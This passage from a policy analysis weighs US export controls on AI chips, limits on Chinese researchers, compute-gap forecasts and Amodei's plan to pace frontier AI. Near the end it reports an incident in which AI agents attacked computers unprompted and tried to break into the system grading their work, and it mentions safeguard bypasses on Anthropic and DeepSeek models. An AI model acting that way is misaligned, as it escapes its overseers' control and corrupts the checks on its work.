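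These results are convincing for the companies studied, but they are weaker evidence about AI chips, because the study covers restrictions on named Chinese organisations in many industries and its share price data end in 2022, just as the controls on AI chips began. A fall in share price also reflects investors' expectations of future profits, not revenue already lost. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* objects that most critics of export controls, including Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's four economists, play down or ignore the threat to national security. The study mentions possible security gains but measures only the costs.

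### Have American companies cut their research?

Nvidia and its allies argue that lost sales eventually weaken American technology, because companies pay for research out of revenue. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked for this effect in 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It used earnings calls to sort the companies by whether the controls had affected them, then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after.

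| Controls | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth in research spending, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| AI chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

Patent applications also rose 21% among the companies affected by the Huawei listing, compared with 12% among the others. No company's management told investors that the 2019 restrictions had reduced its innovation.

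The 2022 comparison doesn't show that the controls helped research. The controls covered the most advanced AI chips and equipment, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Their research spending might have grown even faster if they could have sold freely to China. The study's sample was also drawn from companies in a leading share index in September 2024, which could leave out any that had done badly enough to drop out. Patent data after 2022 were not yet available, and two years is a short time for damage to research to show.

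The New York Fed and CSIS studies can both be right, because restrictions can reduce a company's sales without making it cut research, especially if other customers are buying more. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington technology policy institute, projects losses of revenue, research and jobs under several levels of separation from China, up to a complete ban on chip exports. Its figures depend on a model of what companies would do, so they are estimates of the harm wider restrictions might cause, not evidence of harm so far.

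Frequent policy changes may do more damage than a stable ban. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that switching controls on and off lets China buy advanced chips some of the time and still leaves American companies unsure whether they will have a market for their next product. Nvidia has designed several chips for China that the US government later restricted. When Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory.

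Nearly half of the 175 companies that answered a US-China Business Council survey said American controls and sanctions had affected them, according to Seth's *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds*. The council represents companies that do business with China, and the figure doesn't show how much the affected companies lost.

### Would selling chips keep Chinese developers on American technology?

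Huang cares less about this year's sales than about which chips developers learn to use. He argues that selling Nvidia chips to China would keep Chinese developers writing for CUDA, so their open models would not lead other countries to buy Huawei's chips.

Patel doubted that sales create this kind of loyalty. He said Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China for years and Apple sold iPhones there, but Chinese companies still built their own cars and phones and now do very well. Huang answered that a driver can easily change brands, while changing computing platforms takes a lot of time and work. His examples were x86, the processor design used in most personal computers, and ARM, the one used in most phones. Both are hard to replace because developers have written so much software for them.

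The history of x86 partly supports him. Decades of Windows software kept businesses buying x86 processors when others were available. But Apple began moving its Macs from x86 to its own ARM-based chips in 2020, and supplied software that let old programs run on the new machines. A large company that controls its own software can change platforms if it has a good enough reason.

AI companies can do the same. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said this takes a lot of work and doesn't make the models run better. Each is probably right about different customers. A large Chinese AI company can rewrite its software for Huawei's chips, particularly if the government wants it to, but a small developer abroad will usually choose chips that work without extra effort.

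Tesla's experience in China was worse than Patel suggested. By November 2024, suppliers in China made more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory, according to *The True Impact*, and those suppliers also sold to Tesla's competitors. Most of its early Chinese employees had reportedly moved to rival companies. Nvidia would teach its competitors less, because it would sell finished chips rather than build factories in China. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the American chip industry's sales to China before 2018 earned revenue and also helped China develop some competitive abilities.

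So far, the most advanced Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips. Chinese chips passed half of their home market in 2026, but Nvidia still led in training frontier models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). This is partly because companies can get around the controls by renting or smuggling Nvidia chips, which lets them keep using CUDA. Moonshot began to consider training on Chinese chips when it faced losing its foreign compute. Better enforcement would therefore deny China more compute and push more of its developers towards Huawei.

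The danger in other countries is further off. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so it has few chips to export, and open models can be adapted to run on Nvidia's chips. Huang's prediction will become more plausible if Huawei solves its supply problems while Chinese open models remain popular.

He also compared chips to telecoms, saying that policies like those Patel favoured had driven the American telecoms industry out of most of the world, but he didn't say which policies he meant. Lucent, a leading American maker of telephone networks, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its mobile network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. Both deals came years before the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei. Telecoms is a good example of how hard it is to recover a lost market, but not of export controls causing the loss.

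### Can American chips be both replaceable and much better?

Patel told Huang that two of his claims seemed incompatible. If Nvidia's chips are so much better than Huawei's that Nvidia would win in open competition, selling them should give China more useful compute. If China can do the same things without them, it is hard to see why Chinese companies want them so badly.

Huang said that buyers who can't get a better chip take the only one available. He also said Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. Both claims can be true because a company might prefer Nvidia's chips at today's prices but manage with Huawei's if it had to, perhaps by using twice as many chips and more electricity.

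However, this answer doesn't deal with Patel's point about compute. Suppose a ban removes an amount of compute X from China, and Chinese chipmakers replace a share r of it:

compute denied to China = X × (1 − r)

If r is close to 1, the ban gives Chinese companies the market and denies China almost none of that compute, as Huang fears. If r is close to 0, it denies China nearly all of that compute and gives Chinese chipmakers few extra sales. So the stronger the argument that Huawei will replace Nvidia, the weaker the argument that a ban protects American security.

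At present r is probably low, because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. A company that loses access to 1,000 Nvidia chips can't easily buy 2,000 more from Huawei unless another customer goes without. Over time r should rise as Chinese factories expand, and guaranteed demand may make it rise faster. Huang's argument is therefore more likely to hold in later years than in 2026. When Patel pressed him, Huang accepted that sales would give China more compute, and said the benefits to American technology were worth it.

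### Did earlier export controls backfire?

Supporters of Huang's view often cite satellites. In 1999, Congress moved commercial communications satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons, after investigations into technical help that American companies had given China following failed rocket launches. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then offered satellites that customers could launch on Chinese rockets because they contained no controlled American parts. American manufacturers lost market share, although a slump in orders after 2000 makes it hard to tell how much the rules contributed. A law signed in January 2013 allowed most of these satellites to return to the ordinary export rules, but not for export to China.

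The satellite rules backfired because European companies could supply nearly the same product. American AI chips are harder to replace, because Nvidia's strongest competitors outside China, such as AMD and Google, are also American, and Washington can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers. Chipmaking equipment is more like satellites, because Europe and Japan have strong manufacturers of their own. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that exports of such equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after the United States restricted sales to China on its own. The Netherlands and Japan have since adopted controls too, which reduces this problem but makes American policy depend on their cooperation.

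During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses CoCom's history to argue that technology controls tend to weaken over time. It also warns that the Soviet Union remained dangerous for decades while its technology lagged behind. China has a much larger commercial economy than the Soviet Union had, so foreign companies lose more by staying out, and Chinese companies have more customers to help them grow. CoCom's history therefore gives reason to expect that today's controls will be harder to maintain, but it is little help in estimating how quickly China could replace advanced chips.

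### What did China gain by restricting rare earths?

China can also retaliate against restrictions by withholding goods that the United States needs. Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes critical minerals and rare earths as part of a relationship in which each country has leverage over the other.

China's controls can also backfire. It cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010 during a dispute with Japan. A study by Alfaro and colleagues, summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that the cuts led to new supplies and more innovation outside China in industries that used the metals. But China still refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. A restriction can stimulate rivals for 15 years without ending their dependence, particularly when governments don't guarantee the new producers enough customers.

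China's licensing rules of April 2025 soon left manufacturers abroad short of magnets. That July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume the H20 sales it had blocked three months earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chips in a trade deal over magnets. The United States also lifted recent restrictions on chip design software that month.

The next round began in late September, when BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced its wider rare-earth controls, and Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. China suspended those controls, and in return Trump dropped the tariff and the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year.

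China therefore used rare earths to win real concessions, but mostly on recent restrictions and weaker chips. The United States still didn't allow sales of EUV machines or Nvidia's best chips. It approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, after the truce, but there is no clear evidence that rare earths were the reason. China's leverage also didn't prevent the remote access rule of November 2026.

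## Does restricting the movement of researchers help or harm?

Broad restrictions on Chinese researchers probably harm the United States more than they protect it, while narrow limits on who can access the most valuable secrets probably help. When the United States turns away a researcher, it loses that person's work, and a Chinese laboratory may gain it. Chip restrictions don't have this drawback while chips are scarce, because the AI chips Nvidia can't sell to China go to other customers, often American ones.

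On the other side, a researcher who comes to the United States can go home again with American training, and occasionally with stolen files.

### How do the gains and losses compare?

Suppose the United States has to decide whether to admit 100 Chinese AI researchers. Count each person's career as one unit of work, and measure the American advantage as the units the United States gets minus the units China gets. Admitting the group then changes that advantage by:

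S − R × (1 + b) + E − T

S is the number of researchers who stay in the United States, R is the number who return to China, and b is the extra value a returnee has gained from American training. E is the number who would have worked on AI in China if the United States had kept them out, and T is the value to China, measured in careers, of any secrets the group passes on.

| Assumptions | S | R | b | E | Admission helps unless thefts are worth more than |
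|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most stay | 87 | 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 152 careers |
| Half go home | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 80 | 55 careers |
| Half go home having learned more, and fewer would have worked on AI in China | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

The numbers for staying and returning in the first row come from the Carnegie study described below, and the rest are invented. The formula slightly understates the case for admission because it leaves out the work returnees did in the United States before leaving. It also assumes people can achieve as much in China as in the United States. If China's shortage of compute halved what they could do there, the threshold in the first row would fall from 152 careers to about 120.

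Whether restrictions help depends heavily on how many researchers stay in the country. If nearly nine in ten stay, only a very damaging theft could justify keeping the whole group out, but if half go home, the decision can be close even without any theft.

### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

The best evidence on AI researchers is a December 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Sheehan and Zhuang. They started with the 675 authors whom MacroPolo had sampled from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had earned an undergraduate degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

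Because the study covered only 100 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even the lower figure means most stayed through a pandemic and six years of worsening relations. The study can't show what younger researchers will do, because everyone in it had already reached the United States and published at a leading conference by 2019. It leaves out people who finished their degrees later and people who never came.

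A headcount also gives every departure equal weight. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. Two others took senior posts at large Chinese technology companies. Losing a few people like Yang could matter more than losing dozens of typical researchers.

The signs for younger people are less encouraging. In the early 2000s, more than 90% of Chinese citizens with American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the share was about 83% in 2023, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. ICAS cites a survey in which Chinese science and engineering students in the United States were roughly split between planning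 to stay and planning to go home. Students often change their plans, so the survey is weaker evidence than a record of where graduates went.

Arrivals seem to have fallen much further. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. This implies that arrivals fell by about 45% between 2017 and 2024, and that about half of the total drop came in 2025. The count covers people of every nationality, so it doesn't show how many fewer came from China.

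Departures get more attention than the falling number of new students, but few scientists have left. CNN's McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 who left American posts for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and late 2025, and only a handful were AI experts. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that the shrinking supply of new students may become a bigger problem than the departures. She is probably right. If established researchers stay but few young ones arrive, the American research workforce will look healthy for years before it begins to shrink.

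### What have restrictions done so far?

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. By the time it dropped the name in early 2022, it had publicly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. Many cases involved researchers who had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year after his arrest.

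*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the research, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, gives a total of 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose from 900 to 2,621 a year, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. The share of scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

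The Initiative doesn't explain the whole 75%. Returns to China had been climbing for years as Chinese universities offered more money and better jobs. Among junior scientists, returns were four to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018 and, in most fields, five to six times that level by 2021. Xie and colleagues say the trend accelerated, but the change is modest, and the pandemic began partway through it. They also counted people rather than calculating rates, so some of the rise may reflect a larger number of Chinese scientists in the United States.

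The survey by Xie and colleagues is better evidence that scientists are afraid than that they are leaving. Of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Xie and colleagues warn that people upset by the China Initiative were probably more likely to answer. Even so, counting only departures would understate the harm, because some scientists may stay but stop applying for grants.

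President Trump took a second measure in May 2020, barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes, known as "military-civil fusion". The State Department said it had revoked more than 1,000 visas by that September. The order is narrower than a ban on all Chinese students, but it excludes people mainly because of where they studied or who paid them. The number of revoked visas doesn't show how many holders would have passed on anything useful, or how many went on to work for the Chinese military anyway.

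The third measure was a $100,000 fee that Trump imposed in September 2025 on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee was not aimed at China, and it generally applied only to workers still abroad. The following March, employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the visa, 38.5% fewer than a year earlier, according to SHRM, an association for human resources managers.

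Several things make that fall hard to interpret. Registrations had already fallen 26.9% the year before, according to EIG Law. The government had also just replaced its random draw with one that favours higher-paid jobs, which discouraged employers from registering people for low-paid jobs. Mintz (2026) reported that there were still enough petitions to fill the annual quota of 85,000. More of the people selected held advanced American degrees (71.5%, up from 57%).

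The new system may therefore have improved an AI researcher's chances. Someone finishing a doctorate in California could usually avoid the fee and would probably get a high salary. Bringing in a researcher from Beijing or Bangalore would have cost an employer another $100,000, which a leading AI company could pay but many startups and universities could not.

The $100,000 H-1B fee is currently blocked. One federal judge upheld it, but in June 2026 a court in Massachusetts ruled that it was an unlawful tax, according to the American Institute of Physics. On 24 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee while the government appeals, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported. Trump has since extended the fee proclamation to September 2027, but the extension has no immediate effect on employers, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation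 Through 2027* (2025).

### How strong is the security case?

Some engineers have stolen AI secrets for use in China. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google, copied confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was setting up a company in China. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In an earlier case, Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, took files on self-driving cars as he prepared to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

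One theft can do far more damage than one departure, because a whole industry can use a copied file. The 152 careers in the first row of the table amount to 4,560 years of work if each lasts 30 years. If China has 20,000 AI researchers and a stolen secret stays useful for two years, the secret would have to make all of them about 11% more productive to be worth as much. The central training methods of a frontier laboratory might be that valuable, but most company secrets would not be. Ding's files on chips would have been of limited use without a factory able to make the chips.

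Matt Sheehan weighed the same question in an article republished by KrASIA. He said nobody can know how many Chinese researchers are spying, but that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and he found it hard to imagine thefts large enough to match that contribution. He did not measure the losses, but the size of that share supports his judgement unless thieves reach the few most valuable secrets.

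Those secrets are a better reason to control access inside companies than to refuse visas. Only a small part of a laboratory's staff needs to handle the numbers that make up an unreleased model. Keeping Chinese citizens out of the country would not stop hackers, disloyal Americans or distillation.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how AI laboratories could vet foreign researchers. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Chipmakers and aerospace companies have long complied by limiting who can see such technology. An AI laboratory could check most employees lightly, look harder at the foreign contacts of those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and investigate most thoroughly the few who could copy a model or switch off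 its safeguards. It could also record what employees ask its internal models, since a model can produce controlled information that isn't stored in any file.

Vetting has problems of its own. California gives job applicants the right to see some background reports, which makes companies reluctant to order confidential checks on foreign influence. Citizens of some partner countries can use licence exceptions that Chinese citizens can't. A check at hiring can also miss someone who decides to steal years later. Still, a laboratory that vets researchers keeps most of the work that its country would lose by excluding them.

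### What happened when Washington restricted access to models?

In June 2026 the US government briefly went much further. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreign people anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

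The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites one person who said officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Neither concern was about Anthropic's employees. However, Just Security relays a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

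On 26 June, the government sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The export rule would have affected recent arrivals most, and their numbers are already falling. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a rule of this kind locks most engineers at leading laboratories out of their employers' best models, because up to 70% of the technical staff there were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because many of those people are now American citizens, and export rules generally don't count permanent residents as foreign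 persons.

A lasting ban would also do more damage now than it would have a few years ago. If AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers anywhere near as much as they think, a researcher barred from the company's best models would get only a small fraction of a colleague's work done, and would have a strong reason to move to a laboratory abroad. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, too short to show whether anyone did.

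### How does China recruit and keep researchers?

China has tried for years to bring its scientists home. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2011, offered income subsidies and money to start a laboratory to early-career researchers overseas. A study of 339 of its first recruits, reported by Physics World, found that before returning they had ranked in the top 10–15% for productivity among comparable scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, and that the programme made them even more productive. Nearly all the recruits were Chinese.

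Returnees may also improve the work of people around them. A 2026 study summarised by the Stanford Center looked at scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad. After their first paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% three years later. If the same is true in AI, a returnee could add more value than the first row of the table assumes. But the study covered chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and the gains were weakest in the life sciences. AI researchers in China already publish at the frontier, so they may have less to learn from returnees.

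In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreigners with qualifications in science and technology, who can apply without an offer from a Chinese employer. It took effect within weeks of the American H-1B fee, which made China look more welcoming by comparison. Few foreigners were interested in the earlier programme, which suggests that Chinese researchers overseas will remain the main source of recruits. American companies still pay more. Lee says they often offer two or three times as much as large Chinese technology companies.

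Beijing also tries to stop people who work in AI from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States because the officials feared that the travelers would reveal secrets or be detained by Washington. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports relied on unnamed sources and don't show how widely the limits apply.

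Travel limits have an advantage over visa bans because the country imposing them keeps its researchers. They may also prevent some leaks and make it harder for American companies to hire Chinese staff. But they cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad, and they give Chinese scientists in California a good reason to stay there if they expect to surrender their passports on returning to China.

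## How does the case for restriction depend on how soon a lead would matter?

The sooner a lead in AI could become lasting, the better chip controls look. They deny China compute soon after they take effect, while most of their drawbacks come later, because the stronger Chinese chip industry that critics fear would need years to build factories and master memory and lithography. Limits on researchers, however, do some harm to the United States from the first day.

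*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), treats timelines and predictions as central to the dispute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than semiconductors. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and a model in 2030 could need millions. On CSIS's view, a stronger Huawei might be acceptable if the US reaches the important stage of AI well ahead.

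The crucial period could also come too soon for new controls to affect it. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, and the November rule lets existing rentals abroad continue until February 2027. If AI began to improve itself rapidly that winter, the rule would have changed very little. The controls help most if the crucial period comes after China's present chips have become too few or too old, but before its own factories can replace them.

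### How large a lead could controls buy?

Rhodium Group's study of 2 December 2026 extends its forecast of the compute gap to 2030 under two American policies. Strict enforcement would end remote access, smuggling and H200 sales. A transactional policy would steer Chinese companies towards renting compute from the large American cloud companies.

Rhodium's gap is between the compute installed in the United States and the compute Chinese companies can use anywhere. The lags in the table come from the earlier formula, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year.

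| American policy | China's own chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Lag implied in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | Grows slowly | 12 times | 17 times | 14 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows fast | 12 times | 5 times | 8 months |
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 times | 5 times | 8 months |
| Transactional | Grows fast | 7 times | 3 times | 5 months |

In 2027 the transactional policy does slightly better than the six times Rhodium expects without strict enforcement, presumably because Rhodium thinks either policy has to begin by stopping smuggling and unregulated rentals. The difference between 12 times and seven times that year amounts to about two and a half months of lead.

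Stopping chip smuggling would be a large job. Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. The largest known smuggling case involved perhaps 60,000. If the estimate is right, a government that only prosecuted the cases it came across would fall far short of Rhodium's strict scenario.

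### What if the controls make China's chip industry grow faster?

Huang and other critics expect tighter controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking. If they are completely right, and China's production grows fast under strict enforcement but slowly under the transactional policy, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement still gives the United States the larger gap in 2027.

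By Rhodium's figures, with strict enforcement and slow growth in China's chip industry, Chinese companies would have about 6% as much compute in 2030 as the United States has installed. Either fast growth in the chip industry or access to American compute would raise that to 20%, and both together would raise it to 33%. Access to American compute and a successful chip industry are therefore worth about the same to China in 2030, and giving up one to get the other would leave it at about 20%.

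This test favors the critics, because it attributes the whole difference between slow and fast growth to the controls. If the controls only made fast growth somewhat more likely, strict enforcement would on average leave China with less compute in 2030. China may also protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the "paucity of orders" for H200s on China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

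The critics' best reply is that the calculation stops in 2030, just as the gaps under the two policies become equal. The next table extends both past 2030. Only the figures for 2027 and 2030 are Rhodium's, and the others assume that each gap keeps shrinking by the same percentage every year.

| Year | Strict enforcement, fast Chinese growth | Transactional policy, slow Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|
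| 2027 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 2028 | 9.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 2029 | 6.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 2030 | 5 times | 5 times |
| 2031 | 3.7 times | 4.5 times |
| 2032 | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 2033 | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |

If the trends held, strict enforcement would give the United States about two and a half months more lead in 2027 and about two and a half months less in 2033. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on when a month of lead matters most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gives better than even odds of a software-only singularity within three years, should favour strict enforcement even if the critics are right about Chinese chips. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, has much more reason to hesitate. The extrapolation is too crude to extend to 2040, but it shows that the disagreement is about timing. Someone who accepts Huang's account of how China would respond,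 or rejects much of Anthropic's case, could still favour strict controls because of something that might happen in 2028.

### What do the compute figures leave out?

The years after 2030 could be worse for the United States than the table suggests. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that a protected home market and vast production capacity give China an advantage of scale that the United States can't match alone. It proposes that Western countries pool their demand and production. Strict controls would therefore serve the United States better after 2030 if it used the early years to build that coalition, and worse if they drove its allies away.

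The compute gap also doesn't measure revenue. American companies would earn more under the transactional policy, though Nvidia can sell most of its chips elsewhere while they are scarce.

Supporters of the transactional policy expect China's dependence on American compute to give Washington influence over it, but the value of that leverage is harder to estimate. The argument is stronger for rented chips than for sold ones, because a cloud company can quickly cut off a customer, while a chip already in China keeps working. A government that thought the dangerous period was several years away might prefer to rent China compute now and withdraw it later. But Chinese companies would know they could lose access, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips from Huawei, and they could use the rented compute in the meantime to build better models.

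China could also retaliate, most obviously by withholding rare earths again. Rhodium thinks fear of this, along with changes in who has influence at the White House, will probably keep the United States from committing fully to either policy. A partial commitment could be worse than either, because restrictions that frighten Chinese buyers but are easy to get around would push those buyers to Huawei without taking much compute away from anyone.

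### What would the United States do with a lead?

With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, an ability that American models gained in 2028 would reach China in 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use the interval to set rules for AI and strengthen their defences. As an example of what early access can do, Anthropic cites the Firefox browser, whose developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic also expects a large lead to bring leverage over Beijing in talks about AI and trade.

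Even Rhodium's largest gap, a factor of 17, implies only the bottom of that range, and it comes two years after Anthropic's date. In the fastest case considered earlier, the same gap would put China less than seven months behind. Each of those months would contain more progress but would give people no extra time to write a law or repair a power grid.

Another reason Anthropic wants distance between the two countries is that, when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

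Those figures are a good reason to care which country's models are strongest, at least for misuse, but they are weaker evidence that a longer lead would make American companies more careful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race one another, and they would still do so if China slowed down. A lead over China would give them time for safety work only if they agreed to use it that way or someone forced them to.

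### Can the United States slow down without losing its lead?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such an arrangement in September 2026. He worried partly about the speed of self-improvement and partly about the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to break into the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then common limits on the pace of AI for companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

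Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning. In November, Amodei (2026) partly answered this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

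According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead. If they slowed more, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

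The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its normal pace, while China continues at a fraction f of that same pace. If f is larger than r, China draws level after L/(f − r) months. Compared with going at full speed, the United States has by then gained this much extra time:

extra time = L × (1 − r) / (f − r)

If China doesn't slow at all, f is 1 and the extra time is exactly L, however hard or gently the United States brakes.

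| American lead | Extra time if only the US slows to half pace | If China also slows to three-quarters pace | If both slow to half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | No fixed limit |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | No fixed limit |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | No fixed limit |

So Amodei's extra year or two is the same 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to get from controls. If China relies on copying American models, it might slow a little even without an agreement. The middle column shows how much that could help.

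The table also shows a difficulty in Anthropic's position, because slowing down uses up the lead. Months spent on safety research can't also serve as a military advantage or a head start in writing the rules. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is fair if an American lead is valuable mainly for strength against China, but it is weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control the systems, because a lead in building them is then worth little until somebody can control them.

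### Do restrictions make an agreement with China harder?

An agreement could give both countries more time than any lead, as the last column shows, so it matters a great deal whether controls make an agreement more or less likely. Strict enforcement adds about two and a half months to the American lead in 2027. In an invented example where an agreement would gain two years for safety work, strict enforcement would on average lose more time than it gained if it lowered the chance of an agreement by more than about 11 percentage points. If it made an agreement more likely, as Anthropic expects, it would gain time from both the longer lead and the better chance of an agreement.

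Beijing's first response was hostile. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". (The Cold War phrase comes from the headline.) The Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that three Chinese researchers objected that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but still wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models.

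A country can negotiate with a rival while restricting its access to technology. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties during the decades when CoCom was keeping Western technology from the Soviet bloc. But Amodei's plan offers China little. China would stay behind, the controls would stay in place, and in return it would get a lower risk of an AI disaster. Chinese leaders would accept that only if they feared such a disaster about as much as Amodei does.

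Salib (2026) starts from the same problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Unlike a policy of keeping export controls whatever China does, this uses restriction as a bargaining tool, and it would work only if Washington were willing to relax the restriction in return.

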